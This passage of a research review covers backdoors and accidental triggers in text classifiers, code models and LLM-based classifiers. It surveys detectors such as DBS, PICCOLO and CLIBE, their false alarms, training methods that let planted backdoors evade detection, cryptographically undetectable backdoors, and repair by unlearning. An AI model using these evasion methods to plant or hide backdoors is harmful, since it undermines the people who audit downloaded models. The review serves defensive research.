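This attack requires the attacker to guess the victim's task. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021, a different group from the one behind DBS) removed that requirement. The group trained a base model to produce one fixed list of numbers, such as all ones, at the classifier token for any text containing the trigger. On clean text, they kept the model's outputs close to those of an untouched copy. For any task the victim chooses, the final network receives the same numbers for every triggered text and so gives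 them all the same label. The attacker can't know in advance which label that will be, so they plant several triggers with different fixed outputs, hoping that each gets a different label. The group tested this on 12 classification datasets and uploaded a backdoored model to Hugging Face, which confirmed that the threat was real.

These planted triggers carry over from a base model to conventionally fine-tuned classifiers, unlike the accidental ones that Xu and colleagues found. A trigger that works both in the base model and after conventional fine-tuning is therefore somewhat suspicious. This test can't identify planted backdoors in a classifier whose base model is clean, because an attacker could have added the backdoor during fine-tuning, which is also when accidental shortcuts form.

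### A threshold on the loss

DBS searches for a trigger towards each label and classifies the model as tampered if the lowest loss it finds is below a threshold $\beta$. Shen and colleagues base this on the explicit assumption that the best trigger in a tampered model has a much lower loss than the best trigger in a clean one.

They set $\beta$ using a quarter of the competition's training models, for which they knew whether each had a backdoor. On the TrojAI models, DBS was right about 95% of the time for sentiment classifiers, 92% for models that pick out names in a text, and 91% to 98% for question answering. For two attacks with subtler triggers, it was right 95% and 100% of the time with a threshold of 0.3. For a third, in which the attacker had trained the model to respond only to the complete trigger, they needed a threshold of 1, and accuracy was 87.5%.

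A loss of 0.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 74% on the target label, and a loss of 1 to about 37%. The right threshold therefore depends on the attack, and a person checking a downloaded model doesn't know the attack.

### PICCOLO's two checks

PICCOLO calls a model tampered if any of its likely trigger words, alone or in a pair, moves more than 90% of the sample texts to the target label. Long planted triggers often escape this check, so PICCOLO has a second one, word discriminativity analysis, which measures whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to the presence of one word:

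1. Take a suspicious word, such as "belief", and insert it at random positions in half of a set of ordinary sentences.
2. Run all the sentences through the model and record the 768-number summary at the classifier token.
3. Train a simple linear model to tell from the summary whether the word is present. This gives each of the 768 numbers a weight, $\theta_i$.
4. Vary each number across its normal range while holding the others fixed, and record how far the gap between the scores for the target label and the original label moves. This gives each number an importance, $I_i$.
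5. Multiply each weight by the matching importance and add up the results:

$$d = \sum_i \theta_i I_i .$$

If $d$ exceeds 170, PICCOLO calls the model tampered.

Suppose, for example, that the summary had only three numbers, with importances of 5, 1 and 0.2. A word with weights of 2, 1 and 0 would score 11. A word with weights of 0, 1 and 2 would score 1.4, because the model records its presence mostly in a number that barely affects the label.

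Almost any word leaves a trace in the summary that a linear model can detect. When Liu and colleagues tried 500 random words on an ordinary BERT model, the linear model detected them with over 90% accuracy on average. PICCOLO therefore checks whether the classifier bases its decision on that trace. In the tampered model with the seven-word trigger ending in "judgements belief", the word "belief" scored 193, while the most suspicious word in a clean model, "ignite", scored at most 119. Without this check, PICCOLO's accuracy on one set of test models fell from 90.7% to 76.9%.

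Liu and colleagues explain that it works because poisoned training data ties a word to a label, so the model learns to detect the word and use it to predict the label. But clean data can also tie a word to a label. In the experiment with actors' names, Eshuijs and colleagues created such a tie using correctly labelled reviews. A high score is therefore good evidence that the classifier relies heavily on a word, but much weaker evidence of how it came to do so.

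### Whether the two findings can both hold

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different cut-offs. Suppose a trigger in a clean classifier moves 85% of texts to the target label with near certainty and leaves the other 15% with a probability of 0.05 on that label. Its average loss is about 0.45. If that probability is 0.001 instead, the loss is about 1.04. With a loss threshold of 0.3, DBS would find this trigger and still correctly classify the model as clean. Tao and colleagues would count the same trigger as a backdoor because it works more than 80% of the time. DBS relies on planted triggers having lower losses than triggers in clean models, which can be true even when the triggers in clean models are strong enough to cause harm.

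Trigger length explains some of the rest. PICCOLO's first check covers triggers of one or two words, while Tao and colleagues allowed up to ten. Most of their 14 classifiers could pass a two-word check and still have a damaging four-word trigger.

Some of the conflict remains. The AG News triggers were two to six words long, so at least one classifier had a two-word trigger with an ASR above 90%, and PICCOLO's first check would probably flag that classifier as tampered. ALBERT's one-word trigger on IMDB has an ASR of 84.78%, just under the cut-off, but PICCOLO measures ASR on only about 20 texts. A trigger with a true ASR of 85% would work on at least 19 out of 20 fresh texts about 18% of the time, and the odds are higher on the texts used to find it.

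The second assumption is harder to assess, because no one appears to have published a discriminativity score for "tomatoes" or any other trigger from the 14 classifiers. Liu and colleagues chose the cut-off of 170 by experiment and describe it as roughly the highest score for any word in any clean classifier. A one-word trigger in a clean model is the obvious candidate for a counterexample, and its score would be quick to calculate.

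Planted triggers probably tend to be stronger than accidental ones of the same length, but the two ranges overlap. A detector can therefore classify most models correctly and still mistake a clean model that learned a bad shortcut for a backdoored one.

### False alarms

The competition results are consistent with this overlap. Adding up the figures that Liu and colleagues report for PICCOLO on TrojAI models gives these totals:

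| Models | Clean models called tampered | Tampered models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, round 5 training set | 74 of 670 (11%) | 737 of 828 (89%) |
| Sentiment, round 5 test set | 11 of 215 (5%) | 205 of 254 (81%) |
| Sentiment, round 6 | 19 of 264 (7%) | 234 of 264 (89%) |
| Picking out names, round 7 | 9 of 288 (3%) | 247 of 288 (86%) |

Across the three sentiment sets, PICCOLO wrongly flagged about 9% of clean models and caught about 87% of tampered ones. The older method GBDA wrongly flagged 22% of the same clean models.

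About half the models in the competition had been tampered with, so nine out of ten alarms were correct. The share on a model hub is presumably much smaller. If it were 1%, a scan of 1,000 models would catch about nine of the ten tampered models but also flag about 90 clean ones, so only one alarm in eleven would be correct. The false-alarm rate could well be higher on a hub, because hub models vary more than the competition models, which the organisers made with a common procedure.

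Image scanners raise false alarms for a related reason. A scanner that looks for a pattern that makes the model classify pictures of one class as another may find the features that distinguish the two classes. A check called symmetric feature differencing compares the pattern with those features and dismisses it if they match. On TrojAI's image models, the check removed most of the false alarms but also missed some tampered models that the scanners had caught.

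The competition also showed how a detector can score well without a general method. In round 5, many triggers appeared in both the training and the test models. Liu and colleagues point out that contestants could therefore do well by training a program to recognise familiar triggers, which would be little use against an attacker who chose a new one. PICCOLO's entry in that round used such a program to improve its score, but the results in the table do not include its use.

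### Backdoors that detectors miss

Missed backdoors are just as big a problem. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) first ran three detectors on 140 sentiment models from a later TrojAI round, half of which had been tampered with. The third detector, which they call the meta classifier, learns to recognise tampered models from their weight statistics.

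| Detector | Clean models correctly passed | Tampered models caught |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta classifier | 100% | 69% |

They then planted backdoors in RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and hate speech, using a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. They varied how hard they trained the backdoor:

| Training | Share of altered texts | Learning rate | When training stopped |
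|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | once the ASR reached 70% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | once the ASR reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 passes through the data |

Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 combinations. Both conservative and aggressive training made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them. In the worst case, the meta classifier went from catching every backdoored hate-speech model to catching none. PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review models even after moderate training. Its good average on the competition models hid this weakness.

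Conservative and aggressive training cause different problems for a trigger search. In one example, the planted trigger had a loss of about 0.6 after moderate training and about 5.0 after conservative training. The search could still reach the trigger after conservative training, but the loss was too high for the detector to flag it as planted. After aggressive training, the model responded only to the exact trigger. Similar inputs gave almost no gradient towards it, so the search had little to guide it.

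Shen and colleagues had tried something similar against DBS by training the attacker's model to stop lowering the trigger's loss once it reached a floor. On sentiment models, a floor of 0.5 lowered detection accuracy from 95% to 85% and the ASR from 99% to 85%. A floor of 1 lowered them to 65% and 53%. They concluded that an attacker can't easily have both a strong trigger and a loss high enough to escape detection. The later results give reason to doubt that this is true in general, because conservative training continued until the backdoor worked on at least 70% of texts, which might be enough for an attacker who wants to get spam through a filter.

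A conservatively planted trigger resembles an accidental one because it works on most texts, has a moderate or high loss and needed only a small number of training examples. Lowering the DBS threshold to avoid false alarms on clean models would miss more of these planted triggers, and raising it would flag more accidental triggers as planted.

### Discounting words that belong to a class

Newer detectors try to reduce the overlap by ignoring words that naturally suggest the target label. Li and colleagues argue that a model that reads "magnificent" as positive, for example, is not really wrong, and that an attacker wouldn't choose the word as a trigger because it would be easy to spot.

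Their 2025 method, BABI, penalises such words by comparing lists of numbers from inside the model. If $\phi(z)$ is the list that the model produces for a candidate trigger $z$ on its own, and $\phi(x)$ is the list for a genuine text $x$ from the target class, the penalty is

$$K_t(z) = \text{average of } \cos\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(z)\big)$$

over a small sample of such texts. "Magnificent" should produce numbers similar to those of positive reviews, and "seriously" should not. CSO, the group's 2026 method, compares directions of movement instead.

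BABI then measures how many texts the best candidates push to each label, and how confidently. If one label is far easier to reach than the others, it flags the model as tampered with. Because it compares labels within one model, it needs no collection of clean models to set a threshold. Li and colleagues note that someone who had a clean model for the task could use it instead of the suspect one.

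In their test on five clean and five tampered models, these two measurements separated every planted backdoor from all the other cases. The test was so small that, even with no false alarms on the five clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45%. The test also showed only that a dividing line exists, which is easier than fixing one in advance and testing it on new models.

A detector that discounts class words separates words that suggest a label from words that don't, which is not quite the same as separating accidental triggers from planted ones. "Tomatoes" expresses no opinion, so it might escape the penalty and look planted. CSO can also miss a planted trigger made of praise, such as "fabulous magnificent". The replaced embeddings of Kurita and colleagues could cause a similar miss, since they give "cf" the average embedding of words typical of the target class. If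 the model's inner layers process "cf" like those words, the penalty may hide a planted trigger that looks like nonsense to a person.

### Two flagged classifiers on Hugging Face

CLIBE is a detector for dynamic backdoors, in which the trigger is a pattern such as a writing style or a sentence structure instead of fixed words. Its developers scanned 49 popular transformer models on Hugging Face and reported that one had a high probability of containing such a backdoor. They sent their evidence to Hugging Face and named two suspicious BERT-based models in a post on the hub's forum, one that detects toxic comments and one that classifies IMDB reviews.

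For most of the evidence in the post, the researchers had the language model GPT-2 continue the beginning of a text and ran the result through the classifiers. Many of the continuations repeated a phrase over and over, or used a sentence pattern such as "I'm not sure …, but I'm …". According to the post, the toxicity classifier labelled almost any toxic comment written this way as harmless, while most other models still labelled them correctly. The researchers argued that a weakness specific to one model was more likely to be a planted backdoor than an ordinary vulnerability.

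The tests seem to show a real fault. If repeating a phrase gets toxic comments past a filter, people can exploit that whatever the cause. But the tests are much weaker evidence of tampering. Accidental triggers don't always transfer between models either. In image experiments by Tao and colleagues, triggers found on one architecture rarely worked on another. Repetitive text from GPT-2 is also unlike most comments people write, and a classifier can easily misclassify text unlike its training data.

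Scanning more models also tends to produce more false alarms. In a scan of 49 clean models, a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate would be expected to flag about one. Li and colleagues note that CLIBE needs a set of clean models to calibrate its threshold and has at least four settings to choose, so its false-alarm rate on a hub may differ from the rate in its own tests.

JungleLee's model card for the toxicity classifier describes ordinary training on 90% of a public file from a competition on Kaggle, a data science site. It reports an AUC of 0.95 on 1,500 held-out comments, which means the model gives a random toxic comment a higher toxicity score than a random harmless one 95% of the time. We would expect both a clean model and a competently tampered one to score well on normal comments.

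Because the data are public, anyone could fine-tune several copies of BERT on them and test the copies on the same texts. If the new copies failed in the same way, the fault would almost certainly come from the data or from BERT. If none of them failed, tampering would be more plausible, though an unusual training setting or an undocumented cleaning step could also explain the difference.

No one appears to have published such a test, or a reply from Hugging Face or the uploaders that settles the matter. Nobody has publicly shown that the training data contained altered texts or that anyone changed the weights after training. The evidence therefore gives no basis for accusing either uploader. Even if one of the models contains a planted backdoor, its uploader could have unknowingly got it from someone else's data or weights.

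A file listing for JungleLee's *bert-toxic-comment-classification* shows that the model is still available for download and that its files are labeled "Safe". Such labels come from scans for malicious code that could run when someone opens a file. The scans don't test how the model classifies text, so the label is not evidence for or against the researchers' suspicion.

### Whether a planted backdoor can be undetectable

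All these detectors fail on some backdoors, but that doesn't show whether a better one could catch them all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, gives two constructions that limit detection under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model, which gives the attacker's chosen label whenever an input carries a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the original model. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights. The attacker trains the model by the normal procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses. The proof that this backdoor is hidden applies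 to random-feature models, a simple type whose first layer is random instead of learned, and does not extend to a fine-tuned BERT classifier.

The second result is more relevant to a model hub, where anyone can download the weights. Later researchers have built cryptographic routines directly into a transformer's weights, so the concern is not limited to simple models. But all these methods require the attacker to do more than add mislabelled texts to the training data, the method used for most planted backdoors in the literature on text.

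Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that mislabelled data alone can't produce the same kind of protection. Let $V$ be the attacker's rule, with $V(x)=1$ if text $x$ contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker prepares a sample $S$ of texts labelled by this rule and trains a model on it. Anyone can then use that model to guess whether a new text contains a trigger, by checking whether the backdoor fires:

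$$h_S(x) = B\big(\text{Train}(S),\,x\big),$$

where $B$ is 1 if the model gives the attacker's output. If the backdoor misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires by mistake on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other texts, then $h_S$ is wrong on at most the larger of the two shares. The attacker's training is thus itself a way to learn the rule from examples. A defender with a similar sample could run the same training and learn the rule equally well. If a rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning in the first place.

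Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the theorem. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and each rule was kept secret from the defender. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders trained on labelled examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 positions, both sides stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

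The theorem doesn't make detection easy, because it assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, and someone who has just downloaded a classifier has none. Kaneko states that reconstructing the rule is a separate problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. To test what a defender could do with only the model, Kaneko used PICCOLO to propose likely triggers and labelled them by the backdoored model's responses. The backdoor fired only if a text contained every string in a fixed set. For sets of one or two strings, these labels worked as well as perfect ones. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

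## Triggers in larger language models and in models of code

The classifiers that Tao and colleagues tested are small by current standards, and each assigns one of two to four labels. Other studies have found accidental triggers in models that analyse computer programs and in a commercial language model that answers multiple-choice questions. These triggers' success rates range from about 1% to more than 99%, depending at least as much on the task and the definition of success as on the model.

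### TrojAI's section on natural trojans

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, the US research programme behind the detection competitions. It has a section on natural trojans in large language models, but the experiments in that section use only planted triggers. One model, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMa-2, gave harmful answers when a prompt ended in "CalatheaOrnata". The other three were 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. One was clean, and the other two became condescending in response to a trigger word, "thick" for one and "seriously" for the other.

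They measured how much attention each model gave to each word. On two sets of five prompts, each tampered Gemma model gave more attention to its own trigger than the other two models did. They did not search for accidental triggers, or natural trojans, so they report no success rates for them and leave them to future work. Extending the method to these triggers would be difficult because it relies on a clean copy of the model without the trigger, which doesn't exist for an inherent backdoor.

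TrojAI provides some indirect evidence on ordinary classifiers. Reese and colleagues identified the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. In the two sentiment rounds, these made up 52 of 492 clean models, or 11%. Of the 52, 36 came from round 5, and half of those were trained on Amazon grocery reviews, although the round used 11 datasets. Perhaps those reviews produce unusually strong shortcuts, or perhaps the detectors work badly on models trained on them. The analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't establish that any of these models contains a working trigger.

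### Machine code, with one to seven instructions

The best measurements of trigger size come from models of machine code, the instructions a compiler produces from source code for a computer to run. Security analysts often have only these instructions and use models to recover information lost in compilation, such as a function's name or the types of its inputs. In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) searched 15 such models for triggers made of whole instructions.

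Adding an arbitrary instruction could break a program, so for 12 of the models, the researchers used a solver to write new code that contains the trigger but leaves the same values in memory and in the processor's registers. Because the program still does the same thing, the correct answer stays the same, which is less certain when a trigger is added to a film review. For the other three models, which divide raw bytes into instructions or functions, they put the trigger where the program never runs it.

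This table gives the average result and the results for two transformers. Trex looks for similar functions, and StateFormer recovers the types of a function's inputs. "Change" is the number of edits to a function as a share of its original length.

| Trigger size | ASR, average of 15 models | Trex, ASR | Trex, change | StateFormer, ASR | StateFormer, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 instruction | 63.9% | 59.3% | 1.7% | 45.1% | 11.7% |
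| 3 instructions | 86.5% | 89.9% | 5.2% | 77.5% | 35.2% |
| 5 instructions | 92.6% | 96.4% | 8.7% | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| 7 instructions | 95.0% | 98.3% | 12.2% | 94.9% | 82.1% |

The returns diminish much as they do in the older experiments on film reviews. But success here means any wrong answer on a function the model had got right, which is easier to achieve than a chosen wrong answer. When Zhang and colleagues aimed for a chosen label on five models, seven instructions found by search worked 86% to 94% of the time. Seven random instructions worked 0% to 46% of the time, so on one model almost half of the effect required no search.

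They traced one trigger, "mov ebx, edx", to the way compilers handle function inputs. A function usually receives its third input in the register edx, and compilers often copy it to ebx to preserve it. The copy instruction is therefore common in training functions whose third input is an integer, and the model predicts an integer when the instruction is present. Across several models and labels, triggers tended to succeed more often when their instructions were more concentrated in the target class.

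Triggers also worked on DeepDi, a commercial tool that identifies where functions begin and end, which the researchers could not inspect. A three-byte trigger found on another model cut DeepDi's average score from 91.6% to 16.7%.

### Source code, with triggers hidden in names

Chen and colleagues looked for accidental triggers in models that find defects in code, search for code, summarise it or repair it. They fine-tuned three older models, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, for each of these four tasks. They also used two newer models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, without further training, but only to summarise code. With several targets per task, this gave 44 combinations of model, task and target.

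The search used EliBadCode, a method introduced in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) to find and remove planted triggers. It restricts the vocabulary to tokens that can appear in a name, picks a position in each piece of code, and uses gradients to choose better tokens. The trigger becomes the name of a variable or function, so the program runs as before.

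The defect columns below give results for each target label, and the summary and repair columns give averages over four targets. A successful attack replaces a word such as "open" with its opposite in a summary, or a symbol such as "true" with "false" in a repair.

| Model | Sound code labelled defective | Defective code labelled sound | Summaries | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 18.1% | 57.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
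| CodeT5 | 2.8% | 9.9% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| UniXcoder | 62.3% | 73.8% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| StarCoder, 1 billion parameters | | | 5.4% | |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | | | 7.1% | |

These rates don't count code that already had the target label, so ordinary mistakes can't inflate them. But the defect classifiers are right only 60% to 66% of the time on a two-label task, which barely meets the requirement that a backdoored model work well on ordinary inputs. It should be easy to change the predictions of a model that has low confidence on most code. Low accuracy can't fully explain the rates, though, because CodeT5 is about as inaccurate as CodeBERT and far harder to attack.

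In code search, the triggers brought snippets to an average position 26% to 28% of the way down the results. After the model was retrained to ignore the triggers, the average was about 49%, so the triggers seem to have moved snippets up by roughly a fifth of the list.

Planted triggers worked almost every time on the same three defect classifiers. In CodeBERT's last layer, a planted trigger moved the internal representation of a snippet by an average distance of 7.8, compared with 2.8 for an accidental one. Code with a planted trigger formed a separate cluster, but code with an accidental trigger stayed mixed in with ordinary code, so a detector that looks for such clusters would probably miss accidental triggers.

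A single search doesn't find every trigger. Chen and colleagues changed the method so that it restarts after each success and excludes the tokens of earlier triggers. On CodeBERT's defect classifier, the triggers it found shared few tokens and were on average about as strong as those from the original method (22% against 21%).

### When the trigger names the answer

Some of these triggers are weak evidence of a fault. To change "read" to "write" in CodeBERT's summaries, the search produced the name "rite_Length_Write_Write_Write", and for the reverse change it produced "portion_Answer_Read_Read_READ". A programmer who saw only these names would also expect the code to write or read accordingly. A good summary should depend more on what the code does, and CodeBERT's mostly did, since the two names succeeded only 3.8% and 8.3% of the time.

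The defect triggers are more like "tomatoes" in that they are irrelevant to the correct label. For example, renaming one variable to "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" made CodeBERT label a piece of defective code as sound, although a variable's name doesn't affect whether the code checks its inputs.

Chen and colleagues attribute the triggers to biased training data. For code search and summarization, they calculated how strongly each token was associated with the target in the training data. Every CodeBERT trigger they examined contained at least one token whose association was more than three standard deviations above the average. Removing that token weakened the attack much more than removing another token. One search trigger, "align_FN_loads_sam_filename", raised code to a position 31% of the way down the results, but only to 41% when "filename" was removed.

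That experiment shows which token matters, but not that the association is spurious. The trigger was meant to promote code for queries containing "file", and "filename" is reasonable evidence that code deals with files. The five most strongly associated tokens, used as triggers without a search, did only slightly better than random ones. The paper concludes that biased data is the primary cause, but these results better support its more cautious statement that bias can be one of the causes.

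Changing the training procedure made little difference to the triggers. When Chen and colleagues varied seven settings, including batch size and learning rate, the existing triggers for CodeBERT's defect classifier still worked about 40% of the time. In the image experiments, however, smaller batches had weakened the triggers.

They also tested whether triggers transferred between copies of a model fine-tuned on separate data, much as Song and colleagues did with film reviews. Triggers found on a copy trained on Python code still worked on a copy trained on Java, though usually less well. Both copies started from the same base model, but words such as "file" and "open" also mean the same in both languages, so this test doesn't isolate the base model's contribution.

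### A language model that only makes decisions

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, works like a classifier that needs no fine-tuning. A developer writes a question, such as whether a news story is about sports, and Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), a different team from the one behind PICCOLO, looked for short endings that would change a correct "yes" to "no" on many documents.

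Their search needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights. It keeps the 16 best endings so far and makes 64 altered copies by swapping, inserting, deleting or moving words. It scores each copy by the average probability of "no" on ten documents. The words come from a list of about 110 that excludes any naming the subject of the question, such as "sport", "team" and "league" for AG News.

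They ran one search for each of nine datasets and tested the resulting endings on new documents that Jev had classified correctly and confidently. The endings changed Jev's classification of 114 of 264 documents (43%), while a neutral note changed none. The rate ranged from 10% on AG News and on summaries of scientific papers to 67% on patents.

The low figure for AG News is due more to the search than to Jev, because the search on AG News missed a much stronger trigger. An ending found on full scientific papers, with a question about computer science, flipped at least 90% of the AG News stories on which Liu, Wang and Xiao tried it.

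These endings probably work differently from "tomatoes". A typical one is "is 'no' accurate for category of question below". Eight of the nine contain "no" or "false", and "false" is the name of one of Jev's answer options, so they seem to interfere with how Jev connects a text to its options. That would explain why some work on unrelated subjects. Common injected instructions such as "Please output no" changed none of Jev's correct answers, so the endings are not simply commands that it obeys. The exact wording also matters, since no altered version the researchers tested flipped more than 4% of the documents overall.

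The nine endings have 10 to 27 tokens, but the study doesn't report success rates by length. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the number of trigger words on a classifier built from a large language model, so it is not yet known whether one word is enough for such classifiers or how much a tenth word adds.

### Which results can be compared

The studies differ in almost every part of the design:

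| Study | Output | Trigger | Words or instructions searched | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | one of 2 to 4 labels | 1 to 10 words | about 7,000 words with PICCOLO | target label |
| Zhang and colleagues | mostly labels | 1 to 7 instructions | 119,640 instructions | any new error |
| Chen and colleagues, defects | one of 2 labels | part of a name | tokens allowed in names | change to the target label |
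| Chen and colleagues, summaries | free text | part of a name | tokens allowed in names | target word appears |
| Liu, Wang and Xiao | yes or no | 10 to 27 tokens | about 110 words | confident "yes" becomes "no" |

Trigger success rates for free text are the hardest to compare with those for labels. A trigger succeeds against a two-label classifier whenever it flips the label, but it succeeds against a summarization model only if it produces one particular word out of the many possible errors. A 5% success rate on summaries therefore doesn't mean that the model is 17 times safer than a film-review classifier with a rate of 85%. It would be fairer to compare the 5% with how often a random name produces the same word.

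The defect classifiers are the most similar to the film-review classifiers, since both have two labels and the attacker chooses the target. But ALBERT is 89% accurate on IMDB, so a trigger has to overcome far more confident decisions there than in the defect classifiers.

Trigger sizes are also hard to compare. A machine instruction has nine tokens on average, so a three-instruction trigger has about 27, as many as the longest ending for Jev. Dividing by the length of the input doesn't make the sizes comparable. One instruction changes a StateFormer function by 12% of its length and succeeds 45% of the time, while an ending that adds about 0.5% to a full scientific paper flips Jev's answer half the time. The effect of trigger size is clearest within the PELICAN experiment, because it used the same models and the same kind of search at every size.

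A larger dictionary gives a search more possible triggers but also more places to get stuck. Even Jev's 110 words allow more than 10<sup>20</sup> ten-word sequences, so the short list mainly limits what kind of trigger the search can find, ruling out "tomatoes", for example.

### Does a larger model help?

Code summarization is the only task that allows a direct comparison between smaller and larger models, because Chen and colleagues used the same targets and search method for all five. The two larger models, at 5.4% and 7.1%, fall between UniXcoder at 3.6% and CodeT5 at 13.3%, so there is no sign that size protects a model. But the larger models have little more than a billion parameters each and, unlike the smaller ones, were not fine-tuned for the task.

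Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, a much larger model whose weights are not public. They trained a model with 350 million parameters to imitate its summaries, searched the imitation for triggers, and tried them on GPT-3.5. One of the four triggers failed on the imitation. Of the other three, one worked on GPT-3.5 12% of the time and two failed. GPT-3.5 may be more robust, or it may have triggers that the imitation lacks.

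Isolating the effect of size would require models from one family with the same vocabulary. A tester could fine-tune versions with, say, 0.5, 4 and 30 billion parameters on the same IMDB reviews, then search each for triggers of one to ten words that shift predictions towards each of the two labels. As in a comparison of architectures, each size would need several fine-tuned copies, some with planted triggers to check that the search works equally well at every size.

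## Repairing a vulnerable classifier

A user who finds that one word pushes most reviews to "negative" can either change the classifier's weights or filter its input. Researchers developed most of the available methods to counter planted backdoors, and the evidence on text also comes mostly from planted triggers. Tao and colleagues tested defences against inherent backdoors, but only on image models, so their study has no repair results for the 14 text classifiers.

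### Ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the classifier on new labelled texts is the natural first repair to try, since many users already intend to do it. If none of the new texts mentions tomatoes, fine-tuning will not directly train the classifier to treat the word as neutral, although changes elsewhere in the network may weaken the link between the word and a label by chance. If the new texts are film reviews with the same bias as the old ones, fine-tuning may strengthen that link.

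Tao and colleagues measured the triggers' success rates on the 14 classifiers as downloaded, not after further fine-tuning. A user who fine-tunes one of them would need to measure the rates again.

The closest comparison is by Xu and colleagues, who started a step earlier, with a base model. They searched RoBERTa-large for phrases that make it fill in blanks wrongly. The results, such as "Videos Loading Replay", look like scraps of web pages, and Xu and colleagues blame poorly cleaned training text. They then fine-tuned the model for six classification tasks, with only 16 or 64 examples per class, and inserted the triggers into test texts. These are the average success rates, with five-word triggers in the first two rows and single tokens in the third:

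| Trigger | Prompt-based classifiers | Conventionally fine-tuned classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 17.7% | 7.0% |
| Found by searching the clean base model | 49.9% | 9.3% |
| Planted in the base model | 99.5% | not tested |

The rates count any wrong label on a text that the classifier had originally labeled correctly. The attacker could also try three triggers on each text (six if the triggers were planted) and needed only one to work, so the average single trigger found by the search may have succeeded as little as 17% of the time.

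Conventional fine-tuning almost eliminated the effect of the accidental triggers. In the prompt-based classifiers, accidental triggers weakened as the number of training examples grew, while the planted ones still worked nearly every time with 128 examples per class. The success of accidental triggers also depended on the wording of the prompt. On AG News, they succeeded 60.5% of the time when the prompt was only a blank, but only 7.6% when the word "news" followed the blank.

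This is good news for someone who builds a classifier from a base model, but it is less relevant to someone who fine-tunes a finished sentiment classifier on more reviews. Xu and colleagues found that conventional fine-tuning greatly changes the summary at the classifier token, which would explain why the old triggers stop working. A second round of fine-tuning on the same task probably changes the summary much less, because the summary already suits the task.

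A little extra training on clean data may not weaken a planted trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. As a control, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 20 more steps on clean text, about 84 million tokens, and the triggers worked as well as before.

Fine-tuning for a different task can also change a trigger's effect without removing it. In *The Ripple Effect* (2025), Zhang, Shen and colleagues planted the trigger "Trump" in BERT to make a sentiment classifier label texts "negative". They then reused the tampered model to sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories, training only a new final network. With "Trump" as the first word, the new classifier labelled 99.88% of the entries "animal", compared with 6% of the unaltered entries.

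A user who checked that classifier for the old target label would find nothing, because the label no longer exists. The better check is to compare all the labels with and without the suspected word. Zhang and colleagues do this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{Q_j},$$

where $P_j$ is the share of triggered texts that get label $j$ and $Q_j$ is the share of unaltered ones. It is zero if the shares are identical, and here it was 2.79. An attacker can hide this side effect by also training the base model on other tasks, with the trigger present and the labels correct. On a task about product categories, that cut the divergence from 0.96 to 0.001. Normal behaviour on a new task is therefore weak evidence that a base model is clean. Zhang and colleagues left the tampered model's own weights fixed, so full fine-tuning might have weakened the effect.

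### Training the classifier to ignore a known trigger

Once a search has found a trigger, the user can train the classifier to disregard it, which researchers call unlearning. Shen and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y) \;-\; L(f_\theta(x\oplus\hat\delta),\,\hat y)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\hat\delta$ for the trigger that DBS found and $\hat y$ for its target label. The first term keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary texts. The second has a minus sign, so training pushes down the probability of the target label whenever the trigger is present.

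Applied literally, this formula can overcorrect the classifier. A film-review classifier has only two labels, so lowering the probability of "negative" raises the probability of "positive". The classifier could learn to label every review containing "tomatoes" positive, including unfavorable ones. The old trigger's success rate would fall to zero, but "tomatoes" would become a trigger for the positive label.

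The recipe that Shen and colleagues actually used avoids this. They took 10% of the training data, inserted the trigger into a fifth of those texts and kept the correct labels, which teaches the classifier that the trigger carries no information. They tried it on 20 tampered models for each of three tasks:

| Task | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
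| Sentiment | 98.0% | 5.1% | 90.9% | 89.2% |
| Picking out names | 95.7% | 3.2% | 97.8% | 95.9% |
| Question answering | 99.8% | 9.1% | 72.7% | 72.0% |

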